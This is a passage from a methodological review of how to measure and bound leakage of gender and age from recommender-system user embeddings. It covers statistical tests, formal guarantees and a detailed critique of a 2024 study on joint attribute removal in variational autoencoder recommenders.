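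Training more attackers is not a substitute for testing on more users. Suppose 20 attackers, trained from different seeds, have scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the same MovieLens-1M test set. An interval based on the 20 scores would be about ±0.4 points. But if the attackers make nearly the same predictions, the uncertainty about their score on other users is still about ±3 points.

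*AccretionLink* (2026) tests whether control over the order in which a person's posts are released helps an attacker infer attributes such as income. The test used 52 synthetic profiles with 100 pairs of release orders each. The paper handles sampling error well by resampling whole profiles to compute its intervals, so the sample size is 52. Treating all 5,200 pairs as independent could have made the intervals up to ten times too narrow.

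### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

In five-fold cross-validation, each user is in the test set once and in the training set four times, and any two training sets share three quarters of their users. Many papers still divide the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, as if the scores were independent. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation*, explain that using each person for both training and testing makes the errors correlated, so the estimated variance is too small.

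Roth (2026) measured the effect on up to 1,850 datasets in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, where "leakage" means that information from the test data influences a model or its reported score. The 95% intervals contained the true AUC only 55% of the time. Part of this shortfall arose because Roth estimated the true AUC from a held-out half of each dataset, which has its own sampling error, and because five scores are too few for the factor 1.96. Even with independent folds, coverage would have been only about 76%. Leaving out the division by √5 raised coverage to about 87%.

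Repeating cross-validation with new random splits narrows the confidence intervals, even though it adds no information about new people. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports simulations in which intervals calculated from 50 random splits were only 26% as wide as they needed to be to reflect the actual errors.

Holding out one test set for a single use is safer. If there are too few users for that, one can pool the predictions from all folds, so that each user counts once, and compute the standard error from the pooled counts. The resulting confidence interval is still somewhat too narrow because the attackers trained on different folds share training data.

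### Permutation tests and McNemar's test

A permutation test compares an attacker's score with the scores it would get if gender were unrelated to the vectors. The researcher shuffles the gender labels among the users, trains and tests a new attacker on the shuffled labels, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If m of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the score on the real labels, the p-value is (m + 1)/1,000. Because every shuffle goes through the full procedure, the test also accounts for effects of the procedure itself, such as the below-chance bias of leave-one-out evaluation.

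If a removal method used the test users' labels, they have to be shuffled before the removal, as in the control with random labels.

McNemar's test compares two attackers on the same users and uses only two counts, the number of users only the first attacker gets right (b) and the number only the second gets right (c). If the attackers are equally accurate, b and c should be similar, and (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For example, with b = 60 and c = 90 among 1,208 users, the value is 6.0 and the p-value is 0.014. The two accuracies differ by only 2.5 points, so each would lie within the other's 95% interval, and a reader comparing those intervals would miss the difference.

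McNemar's test compares plain accuracy. To compare balanced accuracy, one can resample the test users many times, separately within each gender, and recompute the difference between the two attackers each time. Both methods compare attackers that are already trained, so they do not show whether one type of attacker is better in general. Applying ordinary tests to the scores from cross-validation folds does not solve this problem, because these tests assume that the scores are independent, as *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) points out.

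### The best of many scores

Leakage depends on the strongest attacker, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If twelve attackers have no information about gender and make independent errors, the best of them will average about 52.6% on one fifth of MovieLens-1M and 56.5% on one fifth of MovieLens-100K. Real attackers make similar errors, so the bias is usually smaller. Öztürk and colleagues allow for this bias by counting gender scores of up to 52.5% as near chance.

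Roth's experiments show how this bias depends on sample size. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by test score raised the AUC by 0.115 with 50 rows of data and by 0.039 with 10,000. Choosing the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.137 with 50 rows and by 0.005 with 10,000. Seeds differ mostly by luck, which matters less as the test set grows, whereas some configurations really are better. The aim of a leakage study is to find a better attacker, so only the part of the increase due to luck is a bias.

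The researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the attacker on the tuning users and scoring it once on the test users. *AccretionLink* used its sealed profiles this way, with a Holm correction for four main tests fixed in advance. This correction compares the smallest of the four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. A permutation test can also account for the selection if it records the highest score among all attackers in each shuffle.

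Reporting only a removal method's lowest-leakage setting causes the opposite bias. If 20 settings all have a true score of 53% and independent errors, the lowest measured score will be about 50% on average on the MovieLens-1M test set. Öztürk and colleagues selected each method's best settings on the test data and acknowledge that this favours methods with more settings.

### "Not significant" is not "no leakage"

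When a score is not significantly above 50%, there may be little leakage or too few test users to detect it. The following table assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level. The rows for all users treat the pooled predictions from five folds as independent, which is slightly optimistic.

| Test users | 95% interval at chance | Chance of detecting a true score of 52% | Chance of detecting a true score of 55% | Upper limit if the measured score is 51% |
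|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of MovieLens-100K | ±7.8 | 13% | 35% | 57.6% |
| All of MovieLens-100K | ±3.5 | 30% | 87% | 54.0% |
| One fifth of MovieLens-1M | ±3.1 | 35% | 93% | 53.6% |
| All of MovieLens-1M | ±1.4 | 88% | over 99% | 52.2% |

On one fifth of MovieLens-100K, a test would fail to detect an attacker with a true balanced accuracy of 55% about two times in three. A researcher could deliberately get a non-significant result by testing on fewer people.

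The last column is more informative. It gives an upper limit, equal to the measured score plus 1.645 standard errors, that falls below the attacker's true score in only 5% of studies. A study with several attackers can report the highest of their upper limits. This needs no correction for the number of attackers, because the highest limit is at least as high as the limit for the attacker with the highest true score.

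A researcher can use an equivalence test to decide whether the upper limit is low enough. The researcher must choose a margin, for instance 3 points, before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards tends to be just wide enough for the test to succeed. The test then checks whether the true score lies between 47% and 53%. The range has a lower end because scores well below chance are also evidence of leakage. The test succeeds if the 90% interval lies entirely within this range. On one fifth of MovieLens-1M the interval is ±2.6 points, so only measured scores between about 49.6% and 50.4% would pass. On one fifth of MovieLens-100K it is ±6.6 points, so no score could pass.

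Even a successful equivalence test covers only the attackers in the study. The user codes that determine gender but look random to an attacker would pass it.

### Adding noise to every vector

A limit that covers every attacker requires a restriction on the vectors. Gitiaux and Rangwala add normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to each coordinate. The noise turns each user's vector into a bell-shaped cloud, so each group's density is the average of its users' clouds. One can estimate this density by placing a cloud on each user in a sample. Comparing the two groups' estimated densities then gives an estimate of TV, which determines the best possible balanced accuracy. Without noise, a new user's vector might be unlike any in the sample, but enough noise makes the clouds overlap, so the sample also provides some information about users outside it.

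If no vector is longer than R before the noise, they prove that the average gap between TV and the advantage of an attacker built from these density estimates is at most

2 exp(R²/2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

For all the users of MovieLens-1M, the limit on the gap is 0.13, or 6.5 points of balanced accuracy, if σ = R. It rises to 0.58 if σ is half of R, and to above 7 if σ is a third of R, which rules nothing out because TV never exceeds 1. A useful guarantee therefore needs noise with a standard deviation in every coordinate about equal to the length of the longest vector. With σ = R, any two users are at most two standard deviations apart, so the noise would hide much of what distinguishes their tastes.

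Gitiaux and Rangwala used much less noise in some experiments and judged the estimates by training new attackers. They compared their method with two adversarial ones on artificial data: points on two spirals, where the spiral is the sensitive attribute, and small images, where it is the shape shown. Leakage is the attacker's advantage, 2·BAcc − 1:

| Data and method | Leakage estimated by the method | Leakage found by a new attacker | Reconstruction error |
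|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, adversarial training | 0.04–0.05 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.02–0.09 |
| Spirals, noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Images, adversarial training | 0.02–0.06 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.01 |
| Images, noise | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The noise made the estimates much more reliable, but the new attacker still found more leakage than estimated in both cases, so the estimate alone is not an upper limit. The downside of the noise also varied, since it made the spirals much harder to reconstruct but not the images. Jovanović and colleagues add that the theorem limits only the average gap over many possible samples, not the gap for the particular sample a company has.

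The noise must also stay the same each time the system releases a user's vector. If the system adds new noise each time, someone who collects 100 releases can average them and reduce σ to a tenth. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) notes a related weakness in noisy text vectors. An attacker who submits the same text repeatedly can estimate the amount of noise and probably the vector without it. This does not work for protected texts that the attacker sees only once.

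*Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features* (Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the squared error of any attacker on noisy vectors. The limit is a trained attacker's error on its training data, minus one term for the limited sample and another for the attacker's simplicity. Suppose ages span 60 years with a standard deviation of 12, and an attacker trained on 6,040 users does no better than predicting the mean. The sample term alone then lowers the guaranteed minimum RMSE from 12 years to 9.3, at 95% confidence. The second term is 0 for a linear attacker on two groups with normally distributed vectors and equal covariances. In general it is unknown, and it can be large if the vectors contain information that the trained attacker cannot use.

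### Restricting the number of different vectors

Jovanović and colleagues calculate an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the balanced accuracy of any attacker, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Their encoder, a decision tree, gives every person one of a small number of possible vectors. For each vector, they count how many people from each group received it in a separate sample and calculate an upper confidence limit on how well anyone could guess the group from it. They then average these limits, with an allowance for sampling error, to get the overall limit.

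In an example with health insurance data and age group as the sensitive attribute, a model trained on the vectors treated the two groups differently by 26.2 percentage points. The guaranteed maximum was 39.1 points, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 69.6%. Another 24 classifiers trained on the same vectors all stayed below that maximum, including 12 trained to treat the groups as differently as possible.

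The restriction kept accuracy within 1.5 points of the best in their main experiments, but the loss was often larger when they used the vectors for other tasks. It suits recommenders poorly, because users with the same vector get the same ranking. Allowing more vectors leaves fewer users per vector. If the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M shared 500 vectors, each vector would have about 12 users. Even if half of a group of 12 are women, the 95% interval for the true share of women runs from 21% to 79%.

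### A guarantee that depends on the attacker

FRG, a method by Luo and colleagues, lets the user choose both the largest acceptable difference in treatment, ε, and the probability of exceeding it, δ. It trains an encoder and an attacker on one part of the data and measures the attacker's advantage on another. If the upper confidence limit on that advantage is at most ε, FRG returns the encoder; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

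FRG works with ordinary continuous vectors, and its limits are much tighter than those of Jovanović and colleagues, which were often several times the chosen ε. But the proof assumes the best possible attacker, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a trained neural network, so the guarantee fails if an attacker stronger than that network exists. The proof also assumes independent users and a sample large enough for the estimates to be roughly normally distributed.

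In Luo and colleagues' experiments, with δ = 0.1, FRG stayed within ε in at least 90% of 20 runs for each setting. With so few runs, even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Luo and colleagues also tested only the attackers they trained.

These guarantees don't automatically apply to users from another population. An encoder with low leakage among Californian adults may leak more in another country, where age or gender relates differently to the rest of the data.

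### What a leakage report needs

For others to check a claim about leakage, the report should include:

- **The vectors:** which model and training stage they come from, whether they are means or random draws, and whether any added noise stays the same between releases.
- **The people:** how many members of each class the attacker's training, tuning and test sets contain, whether anyone appears in more than one set, and whether the removal used the test users' labels.
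- **The attackers:** every type and setting tried, any rescaling and class weights, the data used to choose among them, and the score of each one.
- **The scores:** the share of each class predicted correctly, before and after removal, from which readers can calculate balanced accuracy and its standard error; for age, the MAE with the constant-predictor baseline and the standard error of the difference.
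- **The repetitions:** separate results for each attacker seed and each retraining of the representation, with intervals based on the number of people.
- **The limit:** the upper limit, its confidence level, any equivalence margin and when the researchers chose it, and whether the limit covers the attackers tested or all attackers. If it covers all attackers, the report should also give the assumptions behind it.
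- **The usefulness of the vectors:** recommendation quality, or performance on the intended task, for exactly the vectors that the attackers received.

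## One study read with all three measures

In *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024) tried to remove gender and age from MultVAE's user vectors at the same time. They used all three measures on the same vectors: balanced accuracy for gender, mean absolute error for age, and t-SNE maps with density curves for distribution overlap. Their method, AdvXMultVAE, is called AdvX in the LEGO study.

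### Two adversaries and 36 settings

Adv-MultVAE, the earlier method of Ganhör and colleagues, has a single training adversary that predicts gender. AdvXMultVAE has one adversary per attribute. The gender adversary minimises cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers, with weights that make up for the shortage of women. The age adversary minimises squared error. Gradient reversal has a separate strength for each, λ_G for gender and λ_A for age, so training pushes every user's vector z in the direction

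−∂L_rec/∂z + λ_G ∂L_gender/∂z + λ_A ∂L_age/∂z

Escobedo and colleagues tried 0, 1, 200, 400, 600 and 800 for each strength, which makes 36 combinations. One of them is plain MultVAE, five remove only gender, five remove only age and 25 remove both.

They used MovieLens-1M and LFM-2b-100k, a dataset with 7,012 men and 1,651 women from the music site Last.fm. In each of five folds they held out a fifth of the users for testing and a fifth of the rest for tuning. They trained the recommender and its adversaries for 200 passes through the data, froze the encoder, and then trained new attackers for 50 passes.

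Two features of this design make the test stricter than many others. The removal step used no data from the test users, so the scores apply to new users and avoid the artificial below-chance results that editing a whole table can cause. The attackers also took the encoder's means as input, whereas the adversaries had received only random draws around those means.

Every attacker is a network with one hidden layer, the same architecture as the adversaries. This is a weakness because a single type of attacker can miss much of the attribute information that remains after adversarial training, as the comparison by Feng and colleagues showed. The paper also mentions class weights only for the adversaries. If the attackers were trained without them, some of their low scores may come from predicting "man" too often.

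The table gives the main results, with standard deviations over the five folds. A ranking quality of 100 means a perfect top ten. I added the last column by conversion.

| Data | Removal | Ranking quality | Gender, balanced accuracy (%) | Age error (%) | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | None | 62.7 | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 14.45 ± 0.38 | 8.7 |
| | Gender only | 61.2 | 59.1 ± 5.6 | 14.52 ± 0.47 | 8.7 |
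| | Both, best setting for gender | 61.2 | 57.1 ± 5.7 | 16.91 ± 0.39 | 10.1 |
| | Age only | 62.5 | 69.3 ± 1.6 | 17.10 ± 0.42 | 10.3 |
| | Both, best setting for age | 61.1 | 59.0 ± 3.8 | 17.09 ± 0.43 | 10.3 |
| Music | None | 47.5 | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 4.28 ± 0.16 | 5.1 |
| | Gender only | 46.5 | 53.0 ± 2.5 | 4.32 ± 0.18 | 5.2 |
| | Both, best setting for gender | 45.9 | 52.8 ± 1.8 | 4.33 ± 0.16 | 5.2 |
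| | Age only | 47.4 | 68.0 ± 1.4 | 4.37 ± 0.13 | 5.2 |
| | Both, best setting for age | 46.8 | 53.4 ± 1.6 | 4.40 ± 0.16 | 5.3 |

### Age errors in years

Escobedo and colleagues rescaled ages to a range of 60 years for MovieLens-1M and 120 years for the music data, and report age errors as percentages. Converting these errors to years assumes that they are percentages of the two ranges. This is fairly safe for MovieLens-1M, because if the error of 14.45 on the unprotected vectors were already in years, the attacker would have done much worse than a constant guess.

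The percentages are misleading to compare because age error is divided by a range of 60 years for films and 120 years for music. On the unprotected vectors, the error for films is more than three times the error for music when expressed as a percentage (14.45% against 4.28%), but only about 1.7 times when expressed in years (8.7 against 5.1).

### The age baseline on MovieLens-1M

The paper gives no constant-predictor baseline, but the MovieLens-1M age groups are enough to calculate one:

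| Age range | Code in the file | Users | Error if the prediction is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 1 | 222 | 24 |
| 18–24 | 18 | 1,103 | 7 |
| 25–34 | 25 | 2,096 | 0 |
| 35–44 | 35 | 1,193 | 10 |
| 45–49 | 45 | 550 | 20 |
| 50–55 | 50 | 496 | 25 |
| 56 or over | 56 | 380 | 31 |

These counts give a mean of 30.6, a standard deviation of 12.9 and a median of 25, the same values that Escobedo and colleagues report. They also agree with *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025), in which 3.68% of the users are under 18 and 81.82% are between 18 and 49. The matching mean implies that Escobedo and colleagues used the codes as ages, including an age of 1 for everyone under 18.

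Predicting the median age, 25, for everyone gives an average error of 9.96 years, and predicting the mean gives 10.71. The attacker's error of 8.7 years on the unprotected vectors was only 13% below the median baseline and 19% below the mean baseline. For jointly normal values, a 13% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so the vectors contained some information about age.

*Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis* (Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri, 2021) found a similarly modest signal in this dataset. The study described each user by the genres, age ratings and violent or sexual content of the films they had rated. Its best classifier placed 41% of users in the correct age range out of seven, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the largest range. With three broader groups, it reached 65%, compared with 57% for always choosing "young".

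After removal, the attacker's error of 10.3 years lies between the two baselines. It is 0.3 years worse than predicting 25 for everyone, but that extra error adds no privacy. The attackers probably minimised squared error, as the adversaries did, so predicting the mean for everyone is the fairer baseline. The attacker is still 0.45 years better than that baseline, about a fifth of its advantage before removal.

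The reported error does not show which of these readings is correct. An attacker that predicted 27.3 for everyone would have the same error of 10.3 years, although its predictions would contain no information about age. An attacker that recognised 103 of the 222 users under 18 with certainty and predicted the average age of the remaining users for everyone else would also have this error. R² would distinguish the two, because it is slightly negative for the first attacker and clearly positive for the second.

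The baseline also explains why, in the 36 settings, Escobedo and colleagues saw the age error stop rising once λ_A reached about 400. They suggested that removal might have reached a saturation point. On their scale, the median baseline is 16.6% and the mean baseline is 17.8%. An attacker that ignores the vectors and predicts roughly the same age for everyone will have an error in that range, however much stronger the removal becomes.

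Coding minors as age 1 also affects these numbers. Users under 18 make up 3.7% of the dataset but contribute 9% of the median baseline's error. Identifying every minor, while learning nothing else about users' ages, would lower that error by 0.88 years, two thirds of the attacker's advantage over the median on the unprotected vectors. If minors were coded as 16, a more realistic age, identifying them all would lower the error by only a third of a year.

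### Little age signal in the music data

On the music data, removal raised the age error by about seven weeks, from 5.14 to 5.28 years. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that the age distribution differs from that of MovieLens-1M and that listeners' tastes are less closely related to the age they declare on Last.fm.

The ages are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years and a median of 23. Ungruh and colleagues analysed another collection of Last.fm histories and describe its age distribution as similar to that of LFM-2b, the source of the music data. About 80% of the users in their collection were aged 17 to 29, so predicting the same age for every user is already fairly accurate.

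An exact baseline needs the full list of ages, and Ungruh and colleagues note that LFM-2b is no longer available. The published mean of 25.4 and median of 23 allow a rough estimate. An exponential curve that starts at 17.6 years has the same mean and median, and its standard deviation of 7.8 is close to the real one. For that curve, predicting the median gives an error of 5.4 years and predicting the mean gives 5.8.

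By this estimate, the attacker was only 5% better than the median baseline before removal, so the method had little leakage to remove. After removal, the attacker still had about half of its advantage over the median baseline and about three quarters of its advantage over the mean baseline.

The scale may also have weakened the removal. An adversary that predicts the mean age has a squared error of (12.9/60)² = 0.046 on MovieLens-1M but only (8.4/120)² = 0.005 on the music data. At the same λ_A, age therefore influenced the music vectors much less. Escobedo and colleagues suspect that differences in gradient size between the two adversaries affected their results.

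### Is removing both attributes better for gender?

Joint removal greatly reduced gender leakage. Balanced accuracy dropped by 12.7 points on MovieLens-1M, nearly five times the standard error calculated by treating the folds as independent, and by 14.2 points on the music data. It remained above chance on both datasets. The 52.8% on the music data is only 2.8 points above chance, but with 8,663 test users in total, that is about four standard errors.

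The comparison between the two methods is much less certain. On MovieLens-1M, balanced accuracy was 57.1% after joint removal and 59.1% after gender-only removal, a difference of 1.9 points before rounding. The standard deviations over folds are 5.6 and 5.7 points. Even if the folds were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, almost twice the difference itself.

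Random selection of test users explains only a small part of that variation, about 1.6 points per fold, which is close to the 1.8 points observed without removal. The rest must come mainly from training, so the same method with the same settings removed much more gender information in some runs than in others. With a mean of 57.1% and a standard deviation of 5.7, at least one of the five folds must have scored nearly 60% or more. A company that trains the model once gets the result of a single run rather than the average. Age errors were far more stable and varied between folds no more than they would with a constant prediction.

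Escobedo and colleagues also report significance tests, but inconsistently. In their results table, they mark the 57.1% as significantly different from the gender-only result, but in the text they say that the gender score of AdvXMultVAE is the only best result that is not significant.

The study pooled the users from all folds and applied McNemar's test, which compares plain accuracy. If, for half of the 6,040 users, only one of the two attackers was correct, a difference of 1.8 percentage points would be significant. Such a result would apply only to these trained networks and would not show that one method is better in general.

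Pooling so many users can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. On the music data, Escobedo and colleagues mark the age error after joint removal, 4.40%, as significantly higher than the 4.37% after age-only removal, a difference of about 13 days.

Joint removal had another advantage in the gender comparison: more of its settings could produce a low score. Gender leakage fell clearly only when λ_G was 200 or more, which leaves four gender-only settings and 20 joint ones. If all 24 had the same true leakage and their averages varied independently with a standard error of 2.5 points, as the fold deviations suggest, the best of 20 would on average score about 2.1 points lower than the best of four, slightly more than the reported difference. Real settings are not all equally good, but luck alone could produce a gap of this size.

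The best joint setting for gender was λ_G = 400 and λ_A = 400, and leakage tended to rise again from λ_G = 600. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that strong reversal steers the encoder too far towards the adversaries' objectives. This is plausible because a reversed gradient can add label information to the vectors. But results varied so much between runs that the exact position of the minimum may also be due to chance.

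Ganhör and colleagues had earlier reported 57.2% for gender-only removal on MovieLens-1M, almost the same as joint removal achieved in this study, but their method lost more ranking quality.

### Density curves of predicted gender

The paper's figure shows t-SNE maps of MovieLens-1M users for plain MultVAE, gender-only removal and joint removal. Density curves for two groups run along the edges of each map. Escobedo and colleagues observe that the curves overlap most after joint removal and conclude that this method "yields the most privacy-preserving" vectors.

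The two groups in these curves are the users the attacker classified as men and those it classified as women, whatever their actual gender. The curves therefore describe the attacker's predictions, as do the maps of predicted labels by Li and colleagues, and they also depend on the arbitrary t-SNE axes. If an attacker predicts at random, its two groups are random samples of the same users, and their curves will nearly coincide whatever the vectors contain.

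The balanced accuracies are better evidence of how much the true groups overlap than the figure is. Averaged over folds, they imply that men's and women's vectors overlap by at most 60% without removal, 82% with gender-only removal and 86% with joint removal. Even if the last two overlaps were exactly 82% and 86%, a reader could hardly tell them apart by eye, and a map of a single training run could easily reverse their order.

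A more useful figure would plot the distribution of the attacker's scores for test users, with separate curves for users recorded as men and as women. Readers could then find the balanced accuracy from the curves at the attacker's threshold. One panel per fold would also show the large variation between training runs.

### A rerun by another group

In their 2025 comparison for LEGO, Yu and colleagues used AdvX to remove gender alone, with MultVAE on MovieLens-1M. The attacker's balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over ten runs. The matching result from Escobedo and colleagues is the 59.1% for gender-only removal, because AdvX has a single adversary when it removes a single attribute.

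The attackers in the two studies did about equally well on unprotected vectors, 72.1% and 69.8%, so attacker strength is probably not the main reason for the difference. Yu and colleagues trained MultVAE for 20 passes instead of 200, so the adversary had less time to train. They set the reversal strength to 600, the value at which Escobedo and colleagues had seen gender leakage start to rise again. They were also testing AdvX against their own method, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

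The loss of ranking quality was also very different, at 46% in the rerun (from 4.40 to 2.37) and 2.5% in the original study. The absolute values are not comparable between the two studies, because Yu and colleagues hid only one film per user for the recommender to find, but a loss of nearly half is still serious.

The study's results for removing gender and age together seem at first to favour joint removal. Average balanced accuracy for the two attributes fell from 68.1% to 41.0%, just below the chance level of 41.7%. If age was at chance, gender must have been at about 48.6%, far below the 63.7% after removing gender alone.

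But this average has a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs, while the micro-averaged F1, which equals plain accuracy, has a standard deviation of only 0.17. This is hard to interpret because the two scores should vary by similar amounts if the classes are equally large, as they probably were for gender. Ranking quality was even lower, at 2.13. With LightGCN as the recommender, the same joint removal left the average at 61.0%, well above chance.

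### How far the conclusion holds

Escobedo and colleagues conclude that removing gender and age together can be more effective than removing either alone, with a slight loss in recommendation quality. Their evidence that it is more effective is weak. For gender, joint removal is better by 1.9 points on films and 0.2 on music. For age, it is better by 13 days on music but worse by about two days on films.

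They have better evidence for the more practical claim that one model can reduce both kinds of leakage at once. On MovieLens-1M, removing only gender left the attackers' age error at 8.7 years, and removing only age left their gender score at 69.3%. Removing both brought the gender score down to 57.1% and the age error up to 10.1 years in the same model. Compared with removing only gender, joint removal left ranking quality unchanged on films and lowered it by 0.6 points on music. The leakage results hold for attackers with one hidden layer, and the rerun suggests that the loss in ranking quality depends heavily on how one trains the model.

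Testing the stronger claim would take far more training runs. If joint removal really lowered gender leakage by 1.9 points and single runs still varied by 5.6 points, a study would need about 140 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
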